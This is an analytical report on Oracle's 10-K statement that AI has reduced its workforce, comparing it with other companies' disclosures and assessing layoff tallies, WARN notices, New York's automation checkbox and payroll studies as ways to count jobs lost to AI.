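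From fiscal 2028, Oracle must break down its main expense lines in more detail, including employee compensation, under a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules. Readers should then be able to see how much Oracle spends on pay within research or sales, which the 10-K does not show now, though they still won't see why the amount changed.

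### Did investors react?

No lawsuit over Oracle's sentence about AI and jobs appears to have become public by early December 2026. The 10-K does describe a proposed class action, which a shareholder filed in federal court in Delaware on February 3, more than four months before the sentence appeared. As Oracle describes it, the suit accuses the company and several of its leaders of making misleading statements about the cloud infrastructure business. Oracle denies the allegations. The plaintiff was due to file a revised complaint in July and could have added new claims.

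An investor who wanted to sue over the sentence would have to show that it was false or misleading and that the truth later caused a loss. No public evidence shows either so far.

Around the time of the filing, Oracle's shares fell 5 percent in regular trading on Monday, June 22, and about another 2 percent overnight, to $171.30, according to RTTNews' *Oracle Cuts About 21,000 Jobs In FY26 Amid Increasing AI Adoption* (2026). The article reports the job cuts and the falling stock together, which makes it easy to assume that one caused the other.

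The larger fall, of 5 percent, probably came before the filing. A time stamp on a copy of the 10-K suggests that Oracle filed it at about 4:13 p.m. in New York, shortly after the market closed. If so, the report cannot have caused that fall unless its contents leaked.

The overnight fall in Oracle's stock after the filing erased about $11 billion of market value. But few people trade overnight, so small orders can move the price. The 10-K also disclosed $260 billion of future lease commitments and $19 billion of equipment purchases agreed after the fiscal year ended, either of which would worry an investor more than a sentence about staffing. The sentence may not have been bad news for shareholders anyway, since the stock should rise if AI really lets Oracle do the same work with fewer people.

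Analysts had little opportunity to respond. Oracle held its earnings call on June 10, before the report came out, so they could not ask executives about the sentence until the next call, in September. TD Cowen had published its estimates of job cuts and savings months earlier, and those were about paying for data centers. There is no sign that any analyst changed a forecast because of what Oracle wrote about AI and its workforce.

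A muted market reaction would make sense because investors already knew about the layoffs, the cost of the restructuring plan and Oracle's use of AI code generators. The 10-K mainly confirmed these in more formal language. A muted reaction would also make a successful lawsuit less likely, because the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal court in Delaware, has held that information is immaterial if its release doesn't move the share price in an efficient market.

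## How does Oracle's statement compare with what other companies have said?

Oracle did something unusual by writing in a filing that AI *had already* reduced its workforce. The payments company Block had connected its smaller workforce with AI tools in a 10-K four months earlier. Several other companies have been blunter in interviews and memos, and some gave a number, which Oracle did not.

### The claim that the disclosure was rare

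The Next Web called the filing "a rare case" of a major technology company putting this argument into a securities disclosure. CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* also calls such disclosures rare. People Matters' *AI technologies may continue to result in reductions to our workforce* more cautiously calls it "one of the clearest statements yet" from a large technology company. None of the three articles counts how many other companies have done the same.

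Parameter wrongly contrasted Oracle's explanation with "standard efficiency measures", because Oracle presents AI in Note 7 as one way to make its operations more efficient.

By June 2026 it was no longer rare for a company to tell investors that AI was a reason for cutting jobs. In September 2025 the German airline Lufthansa told analysts and investors that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of "the increased use of artificial intelligence". Weeks later the Dutch bank ING put nearly 1,000 positions at risk for reasons that included AI. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) reported both cases seven months before Oracle's 10-K. So the claim that such statements are rare can only be right if it is limited to SEC filings.

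### Public explanations and filings

The table compares what six other companies told staff, interviewers or shareholders with what each wrote in a filing. Two of the filings are Forms 8-K, short reports that a company must file within days of certain events, such as committing to a costly plan of job cuts. The rest are 10-Ks.

| Company | Date and jobs | In a memo, interview, letter or press release | In a filing |
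|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | February 2025, about 1,750 | Memo: the company wants to invest more in AI | 8-K: the plan sets investment priorities and supports lasting growth |
| CrowdStrike | May 2025, about 500 | Memo: AI "flattens our hiring curve" | 8-K: the plan makes operations more efficient |
| Salesforce | September 2025, about 4,000 in customer support | Interview: AI means fewer people | 10-K: $586 million in restructuring charges, mainly for workforce reductions, data centers and offices |
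| Amazon | October 2025, about 14,000 corporate | June memo: AI will shrink the corporate workforce | 10-K: Amazon will add employees to support its AI work |
| Intel | 2025, about 23,800 fewer employees | Memo: fewer management layers, less bureaucracy | 10-K: lower costs, fewer layers, focus on core products |
| Block | February 2026, about 4,000 | Shareholder letter: a smaller team can do more with AI tools | 10-K: operating with fewer people depends partly on AI tools |
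| **Oracle** | Fiscal 2026, about 21,000 fewer employees | March press release: AI builds more software "with fewer people" | 10-K: AI has reduced the workforce and may continue to |

The figures for Intel and Oracle are net reductions in headcount, while the others are jobs that companies cut or planned to cut. Part of Intel's reduction came from Altera, a chip business it stopped including in its accounts during the year.

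The next table shows whether each company described AI as already reducing jobs, and whether it gave a number.

| Company | AI's role as the company described it | Number tied to AI | Later retraction, or hiring elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Something to invest in, not a cause | None | Planned to keep hiring in key areas |
| CrowdStrike | Already slowing hiring (memo only) | None | Planned to keep hiring in customer-facing and engineering roles |
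| Salesforce | Already replacing support work (interview) | About 4,000 | Moved hundreds of people to other roles |
| Amazon | Future reductions (memo) | None | Chief executive said October's cuts were not really driven by AI |
| Intel | Not a cause | None | Limited its hiring |
| Block | Already at work (letter), still to be proved (10-K) | About 4,000, the whole cut | No retraction known |
| **Oracle** | Already reducing the workforce (10-K) | None | Began another round of layoffs in September |

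### CrowdStrike named AI to staff but not as a reason in its filing

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) on May 7 that it would cut about 500 positions, or 5 percent of its workforce, at a cost of $36 million to $53 million. SEC rules require such a report to describe the facts and circumstances that led to the plan. CrowdStrike wrote that it wanted to "yield greater efficiencies" as it worked toward $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and did not mention AI in that explanation.

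In a memo attached to the same 8-K, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, gave staff three reasons for the cuts. The first was AI, which he wrote helped the company "innovate from idea to product faster" and saved effort in the front and back office. The other two were growing demand and the need for more people to sell the products and look after customers.

The two explanations carry different legal risks. CrowdStrike filed its description of the plan but attached Kurtz's memo under an item for voluntary disclosures. Companies usually furnish these disclosures rather than file them, so the extra liability under Section 18 doesn't normally apply to the memo. Companies routinely publish staff memos this way, so it doesn't show that CrowdStrike's lawyers doubted what Kurtz had written about AI. But anyone who searched only the filed description for AI would have missed what he wrote.

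Kurtz's claim is also an odd explanation for layoffs. If AI flattens the hiring curve, a growing company can hire fewer new people, but it doesn't have to dismiss 500 of its current employees. CrowdStrike planned to keep hiring, so it may have been moving money from some kinds of jobs to others.

In its 10-K, CrowdStrike discussed its own use of AI as a legal risk to the company rather than a source of harm to its employees. It warned investors that using AI "could expose us to liability", as Claburn pointed out in The Register.

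### Block made the link before Oracle did

Block is the closest precedent. On February 26, 2026, it announced it was cutting about 4,000 employees, reducing its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, wrote to shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's tools "can do more and do it better". He thought most companies were late to realize this.

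Block filed its 10-K the same day, with more cautious wording. *Myths and reality*, in which the workforce-planning software company Orgvue analyzes annual reports, quotes Block's warning that it expected to rely partly on AI tools to operate "with a reduced workforce". Block added that those tools "may not perform as expected" and that the savings might come late or not at all.

Orgvue cites the difference between the letter and the 10-K as a reason to doubt Dorsey's claims. The difference is weak evidence that he exaggerated, because a risk factor has to describe what could go wrong. Oracle's March press release and its 10-K differ in the same way.

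Timing explains much of the difference between Block's 10-K and Oracle's. Block announced its cuts on the day it filed, so it could write only about what it expected from AI, while Oracle was writing after a year of cuts. Block's next annual report, due in early 2027, will be a better comparison because Block will know by then whether the tools worked. If they did, it could also write "have resulted."

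Block also had more to gain from how it presented the news. Its shares rose about 25 percent after the announcement, according to Orgvue. That kind of reaction gives a chief executive a reason to mention AI in a shareholder letter, but much less reason to mention it on page 22 of a 10-K.

### Companies that gave a number

Oracle's statement is more formal than most companies' statements but less informative than some. Oracle did not specify how many positions each of its reasons accounted for, as The American Bazaar (2026) noted. Salesforce, a business-software company, came close to doing so in September 2025, when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an interview that AI agents had allowed it to reduce customer support from about 9,000 people to about 5,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper, cites CNBC's headline on the interview, which quotes Benioff as saying he needed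 "less heads".

That headline describes 4,000 layoffs, but fewer people may have lost their jobs. Salesforce said it no longer needed to fill many support vacancies and had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work. Its total headcount rose from about 76,500 to 83,334 during the fiscal year, probably mostly because it bought Informatica, a data-management company with about 5,000 employees. Even so, readers can learn from Benioff's number which work AI had taken over and roughly how much of it, while Oracle's 10-K gives neither detail.

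In November 2025, HP, which makes computers and printers, announced that it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by the end of fiscal 2028, under a plan to raise productivity "through artificial intelligence adoption and enablement", as CFO Dive (2025) reported. HP expected to save about $1 billion a year by then, after restructuring and other charges of about $650 million. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, said AI would eventually do many employees' tasks "better and faster", according to investingLive's *More on HP* (2025).

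HP gave investors a range for its job cuts, a deadline and an expected saving, none of which Oracle has given for AI. The saving works out at $167,000 to $250,000 per job, which seems high for pay alone, so some of it may come from elsewhere. HP had also announced the same range of cuts, 4,000 to 6,000 jobs, in November 2022, about a week before ChatGPT came out, when PC sales were falling. AI may still be the cause of the newer cuts, but because HP cuts thousands of jobs every few years, the plan's stated purpose isn't enough to establish that.

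Some companies blame AI for job losses without claiming that it does their employees' work. Chegg, which sells online help to students, cut 45 percent of its workforce in October 2025, citing the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google, according to CBS News. Chegg's employees lost their jobs because the company lost business, partly to AI. Oracle says it uses AI to work with fewer people, so a list of "AI layoffs" that includes both companies combines two different explanations for job cuts.

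### Companies that changed their account

Amazon's statements about AI and job cuts shifted within months. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years, although some kinds of work would need more people. In October Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and many readers connected them to his prediction. Two days later Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and attributed them to culture, meaning too many layers of management.

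Even after the correction, CNBC put Amazon in a December headline about companies that "cite AI for 2025 layoffs". *The AI Layoff Trap* lists that article too. Amazon cut another 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026. But its total headcount rose by about 20,000 during 2025, to 1,576,000, because warehouse and delivery staff far outnumber office workers. Readers of Amazon's 10-K could not have detected the corporate cuts from that total, whereas comparing two of Oracle's annual reports clearly shows its headcount fell by 21,000.

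Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its shift to AI in customer service. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. By May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant.

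Oracle's statement would be hard to retract in this way. Even if Oracle rehired every programmer it had dismissed because of AI tools, it would still be true that AI had "resulted" in reductions. Unlike Klarna's claim, Oracle's statement gives the public no number to check against later hiring.

### How often annual reports link AI with job cuts

The closest measure of how rare Oracle's disclosure was comes from Orgvue, which examined 10-Ks from 475 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and recorded the reasons they gave for restructuring. In the latest year, 52 percent of the companies reported a restructuring, and they mentioned AI or automation in connection with fewer than one in ten of these restructurings. That would be fewer than 25 companies if each reported only one restructuring.

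| What Orgvue found in the 10-Ks | Share |
|---|---|
| Restructurings explained by lower costs or a simpler organization | 73% |
| Restructurings explained by changes in markets or locations | 24% |
| Restructurings explained by mergers or sales of businesses | 13% |
| Restructurings that referred to AI or automation | under 10% |
| Companies naming AI as a possible risk | 94% |
| Companies describing a specific internal use of AI | 27% |

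(A restructuring can have several reasons, so the shares don't add up to 100 percent.)

The result supports a modest version of the press claim, that large companies seldom name AI when they explain a restructuring in a 10-K. Statements as direct as Oracle's must be even rarer, because Orgvue's category includes automation of any kind and any reference to AI, even in plans that had not yet affected anyone. But the study measures only what companies write, so a company that cut support staff because of a chatbot and called it "simplification" would count among the 73 percent.

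Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, and it uses the findings to argue that companies need to plan their workforces more. It therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to undercount AI.

So many companies now mention AI in their risk factors that a mention alone means little. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, flagged AI as a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) describes a review of 10-Ks for fiscal 2019 to 2024, which found that by the end of that period AI appeared in reports from every industry in the index, and increasingly in the risk factors.

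Most of these warnings are not about jobs. According to Fortune (2025), one in five S&P companies cited AI-related threats to cybersecurity, and 41 companies listed changing or uncertain regulation. Others warned that their reputations could suffer if an AI product invented facts or treated people unfairly.

Researchers therefore need to look at both what a company says about AI and when it began saying it. In *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties*, Greaves (2025) describes how the research organization Autonomy tracked changes in companies' risk factors from one annual report to the next. This method suits a case like Oracle's, where one new sentence matters more than dozens of old ones. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) covers companies' disclosures about AI in their operations and the rise of corporate narratives about it.

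Headcounts give little sign that Oracle is typical of large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares companies' headcounts from 2016 to 2025 by how far they had adopted AI. In the technology sector, the companies that had adopted AI the most tended to be larger. The study suggests that mass layoffs might not show up in such figures because companies may be hiring for new AI jobs while cutting others, or because the larger losses may still be to come. Orgvue found that 59 percent of information technology companies increased their headcount in the latest year, while 33 percent reduced it.

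### Have other companies adopted Oracle's wording?

It is too early to tell. Companies have to update the risk factors in their quarterly reports (10-Qs) only if those risks have changed materially, so any that adopt similar wording will probably do so in their annual reports (10-Ks). Most large US companies use the calendar year and will publish their next 10-Ks in early 2027. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, is one of the few large technology companies with an annual report due between Oracle's filing and the end of 2026.

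There are good reasons to expect more disclosures like Oracle's. The Alphabet and Facebook rulings made it risky to describe something as a possibility after it has happened, and lawyers who draft risk factors read other companies' filings. A company that has told the public about "AI-driven" cuts would find it awkward to warn in its 10-K that AI *might* affect its staff. Tools such as Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, which marks sentences added since a company's previous report, should make these changes easy to find.

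If the wording spreads, each new example will be less informative. Once it becomes standard, a company may include it because its competitors do, with little thought about how many jobs are involved.

### What is distinctive about Oracle's statement

Oracle's reduction was not unusual in size. Intel's headcount fell by more in 2025, both in number and as a share of its workforce, and Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January. Salesforce and Block rank ahead of Oracle in the number of job cuts they attributed to AI, as Oracle gave no number.

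Oracle's mention of AI in its accounts is more unusual. Companies usually discuss AI and job cuts in memos, interviews and shareholder letters, but Oracle also did so in Note 7. However, the note presents AI as only one of several means, while HP's press release made it far more central to a plan for job cuts.

Oracle's statement is most distinctive for its use of the past tense. Oracle said the reductions had happened, while CrowdStrike described its plan without mentioning AI and Block wrote about what its tools would have to achieve. CXM similarly argues that Oracle was more direct than Meta, which cut 8,000 employees in May 2026, and Microsoft, which offered buyouts to 7 percent of its US workforce in April.

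Only a few of Oracle's statements are that direct. In a comment to CNBC that CXM quotes, Oracle said it would "continually balance our resources" as its cloud and AI businesses grew. Oracle described AI there as a business that needed the right people, not as a tool that had made some of them unnecessary. CrowdStrike told its staff about AI but left it out of the explanation it filed, whereas Oracle mentioned AI in its filing but not in the dismissal emails that have become public.

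## Can such statements be used to count jobs lost to AI?

Adding up statements like Oracle's can't produce a reliable count of jobs lost to AI. The best-known tally of layoffs uses a similar method, and it attributes 142,393 announced US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. New York was the first state to ask employers whether automation had contributed to a layoff, and no company said yes in roughly the first year. Payroll studies don't depend on employers' explanations, but they measure something different, and Oracle's statement can't answer the questions they leave open.

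### The Challenger tally

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. It sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gives, and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
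| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Total** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

(Some of these figures come from subtracting one cumulative total from another.)

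The May figure for job cuts attributed to AI was the highest on record, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). By October it had dropped 97 percent, and in November it rose to more than sixteen times the October level. The figure swings this much because a few large employers can dominate a month's total, not because of changes in AI tools.

The tally also combines cuts planned over different time scales. Human Resources Director (2026) reported in *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* that Procter & Gamble said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. A plan like that can enter the tally years before the last job is cut, and some announced cuts never happen. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, also warns that the count doesn't separate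 cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

The tally covers only a small part of all layoffs. By the government's count, US employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025. Challenger's total for eleven months of 2026 is less than half of that monthly figure.

The main difficulty with counting cuts at a company like Oracle is that each cut is assigned only one reason. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), the cuts listed under each reason add up to the total, so none is counted under two. Oracle gave several reasons without saying how much each contributed, so whoever records its cuts has to choose between "Artificial Intelligence", "Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting", or guess how to divide them. The report also has a separate category for automation, "Technological Update", with 1,353 cuts in the first half of 2026.

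The AI heading also seems to cover more than automation. In April, technology companies often cited their spending on AI. In that month's *Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, commented that the money for the lost roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the jobs themselves. He may well be right, but the heading then counts a job cut to pay for data centers the same as a job that software now does.

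Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, has another objection. He told Fortune (2026) that companies with headlines about AI layoffs often turn out to have written only that they *expect* AI to cover the work: "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." That is a good reason to discount many entries in the tally, but it doesn't apply to Oracle, which wrote that the reductions had already happened.

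### Did Challenger count Oracle's cuts?

Probably in part, but its reports don't show how many or under which reason.

Oracle's March round of layoffs began on the 31st. Two days later, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) noted that Oracle had reportedly started layoffs but had not released a total. The June report, covering the month Oracle filed its 10-K, doesn't name the company. It can't have added Oracle's full net reduction of 21,000 employees, because it counted only 15,503 cuts in the technology industry and 14,029 attributed to AI that month.

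Challenger may have included an outside estimate of Oracle's cuts in its April figures. Texas, where Oracle has its headquarters, had 19,712 announced cuts in April, calculated by subtracting the March and May figures from the running total, compared with 2,015 in May. Challenger assigns cuts to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, so Oracle's could appear under Texas. Another large Texas employer could also explain the number. If the Texas figure does include Oracle, "Restructuring" can't account for much of it, since that heading had only about 4,400 cuts nationwide in April.

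Either way, Challenger would have had to pick a reason in April, more than two months before Oracle put its sentence about AI in the 10-K. Challenger listed 7,423 cuts under AI for all US employers in August and September, so at most that many can have come from Oracle's September round.

A headcount in an annual report can enter Challenger's tally directly. Most of the 18,720 technology cuts in March came from a workforce reduction reported in Dell's annual filing. In the passage that CFO Dive quotes, Dell attributes its lower headcount to cost discipline, reorganizations and limits on outside hiring, and doesn't mention AI. But if "most" means more than half, Dell's cuts were too numerous to fit under "Restructuring" or "Cost-Cutting" that month, so Challenger seems to have put at least some of them under AI. Dell may have cited AI elsewhere, but the number of cuts attributed to AI still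 depends heavily on whoever classifies them.

If Challenger had treated Oracle's 10-K the same way and attributed the full 21,000 to AI, that number would equal 15 percent of the AI total for the year so far. The tally would then have included people who resigned and 12,000 jobs outside the United States. If the April figures already included an estimate for the spring round, it would also have counted some people twice.

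Readers can easily assume that Oracle's full reduction is in the total. The Irish Times (2026) described a dismissed Oracle employee, whom it called Lindsay, directly before giving Challenger's figures, and listed Oracle among dozens of employers that have attributed mass layoffs to AI. The article attributes the cuts to increased investment in AI, but Lindsay said "they were using us to train something that [would] ultimately replace us". Either explanation, investment or automation, would put Lindsay's job in a count of AI layoffs.

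*AI Layoffs Tracker*, a rival count by Lee on the website Layoffs.fyi, explicitly includes technology layoffs that either the company or the press attributed to AI, whether to replace people, to fund AI investment or to respond to a market that AI had disrupted. Its total is therefore not a count of people whom AI has replaced. Oracle's cuts would qualify on the first two grounds.

### Layoff notices

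The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give their employees, the state and the local government 60 days' notice of large layoffs. A layoff generally qualifies if it affects at least 500 people at a single site, or at least 50 who make up a third or more of the site's workforce. Many states publish the notices, which are the closest thing to an official record of who is losing a job and where.

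Federal layoff notices have two weaknesses as a way to count jobs lost to AI. Employers don't have to say whether technology was a cause, and the notices miss layoffs spread thinly over many sites. The second weakness matters for a company with offices across the country and people working from home.

Oracle's notices to states are more useful for finding out which jobs it cut. *AI Cited in a Quarter of March U.S. Layoffs*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reporting, mentions hundreds of software and program roles in those notices. That fits the large fall in research and development. But hundreds of roles are a small part of a net reduction of 9,000 in the United States, and a job title doesn't show why the job ended.

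The notice period also complicates any comparison with the 10-K. An employee who got 60 days' notice on March 31 and stayed on the payroll until the notice period ended would have left on May 30, one day before Oracle counted its workforce. In New York, where the notice period is 90 days, an employee notified on the same date could still have been among the 141,000.

### New York's question about automation

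New York's WARN law covers smaller employers and smaller layoffs than the federal one. It applies to companies with 50 or more employees and can apply to layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state would also ask employers about AI to get "real data" on how technology affects workers, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*.

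Since March 2025, the form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to The National Law Review.

During roughly the same period, Challenger recorded tens of thousands of cuts nationwide for which employers had cited AI. Zero out of more than 160 in New York is hard to reconcile with a national tally in which AI was the leading reason for several months in a row. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, though, because New York is one state and many of the companies in the national tally had no large layoff there.

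One explanation is that AI rarely replaces anyone and companies exaggerate when they talk to investors. The other is that AI does replace workers, but companies avoid admitting it on a government form. Both have some merit. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the company, which sells software for managing layoffs. She told Bloomberg that attributing a layoff to AI carries "real reputational risk". Writing to shareholders about AI can raise a company's stock price, while ticking the box on New York State's form has no such benefit and may attract press attention.

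The wording also gives employers some discretion. A company that lays people off to pay for data centers can honestly leave the box unchecked, and so can one that cut staff for several reasons and decides that automation was not really one of them.

Oracle's 10-K says that AI has reduced the company's workforce but doesn't say where. A notice from Oracle that left the automation box empty for one New York office could therefore be accurate, though the 10-K would make it more awkward.

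### A federal reporting law?

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require public companies and federal agencies to report four numbers to the Department of Labor every quarter: people laid off because of AI, people hired because of it, positions left unfilled because of it, and people in retraining. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to large private companies.

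The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The case for the bill is that Congress is debating unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes without knowing how many people are affected. The bill would also improve on Challenger's tally and New York's checkbox by collecting data on hires and unfilled positions as well as losses. And it would put the same question to every company at the same time, including the many that never mention AI in an announcement.

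Opponents of the bill can point to New York. If employers don't tick a box, there is little reason to think they would volunteer a number, especially if they suspect a tax on automation might follow. The bill counts layoffs "substantially" due to AI, and two honest companies could interpret that word very differently. Reporting also costs money, and the department would struggle to check answers that depend on what a manager was thinking when a position disappeared.

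These problems are serious, but a company that has already told its investors about AI-related job cuts would find it harder to avoid disclosing them on a form that asks for a number than on one with a checkbox. Oracle could hardly report zero such cuts to the Department of Labor after writing in its 10-K that there had been some. It could, however, report a very low number without contradicting the 10-K.

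### What payroll studies measure

Economists who don't trust employers' explanations can look at employment records instead. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed ones by age group. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed.

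In August 2026 the same three researchers put the gap at 19 percent. Their newer study, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found this gap among people at the start of their careers, not across the workforce as a whole.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations that included software development and customer support, and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but their pay and hours did not change significantly, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. The data end in 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could write and test code on their own, so the study is poor evidence about 2026.

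More recent data haven't produced a consensus on whether AI is replacing workers en masse either. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market data company Lightcast, on claims that it is: "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

It is tempting to treat Oracle as a test case for these studies, but it can't be one.

Oracle's US workforce fell by 9,000, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Even if AI caused all of those losses, they would be far too few to show up in a national average. A study that finds no average effect therefore doesn't imply that no company has replaced anyone with AI.

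Oracle also doesn't publish the kind of data the Stanford researchers compare. Their result is about young workers in particular occupations, but the 10-K doesn't break down employees by age, and its "research and development" category includes everyone from new graduates to engineers with decades of experience.

The statistical method is another obstacle. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* removes shocks that hit a whole firm, so that a bad year at one employer isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. If Oracle cut every group of employees by 13 percent, the method would exclude those cuts, even if AI caused them. It would detect only differences between groups within Oracle, for example if employment fell more among junior programmers than among senior salespeople.

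A payroll study can't establish why a company cut jobs any better than Challenger can. If Oracle dismissed junior programmers purely to save money for data centers, their lost jobs would still widen the gap that the study measures, because they would be young people in an exposed occupation.

Companies that make statements about AI and layoffs are not a random sample, either. A company that hires more people because AI has made its product cheaper has no layoff to explain, so it doesn't appear in a collection of such statements, though payroll records would include it.

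### What Oracle would have to report

Oracle would need to publish three things it left out before its statement could be used to count jobs lost to AI: the number of jobs lost in each function, the reason for each group of losses, and the hiring it avoided. An example shows why all three matter. The fall of 7,000 in research and development is real, but every other number is invented.

| Research and development | All reasons | Because AI does the work |
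|---|---|---|
| Laid off | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| Resigned and not replaced | 1,000 | 800 |
| **Fall in headcount** | **7,000** | **3,300** |
| New positions planned but never opened | 700 | 500 |

The number of jobs AI eliminated here depends on what is counted. The answer is 2,500 for a tally of layoffs, 3,300 for someone interested in how many fewer people work at Oracle because of AI, and 3,800 for an economist who wants to know how many jobs would exist without it. A headline writer with only the 10-K would probably say 7,000.

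Job losses from avoided hiring are the easiest to miss because nobody is dismissed, and they may be large. Ford (2026), in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*, reported for Bloomberg that Oracle planned to freeze hiring in its cloud unit and cut jobs in several divisions. A hiring freeze affects people looking for their first job, the group that has fallen behind in the Stanford data. But a canceled position is a lost job only if the company actually planned to fill it, and a company could inflate the figure by counting every position a manager once requested.

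The count would also need a rule for classifying the reasons for cuts. Ford reported that some of the planned cuts were aimed at roles that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. Oracle could count these as AI cuts, but it should report them separately from cuts where a tool had already taken over the work, and say a year later whether its forecast had come true. Cuts made to fund data centers and cuts with more than one cause each need their own line, since assigning every job a single cause would repeat Challenger's problem, even with better data.

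Oracle would also have to separate US jobs from those abroad and state the period covered. Otherwise, anyone combining its figures with layoff notices or another company's report could count the same job twice. Managers would have to record the reason for each cut when they decide on it, before anyone knows which explanation will sound best.
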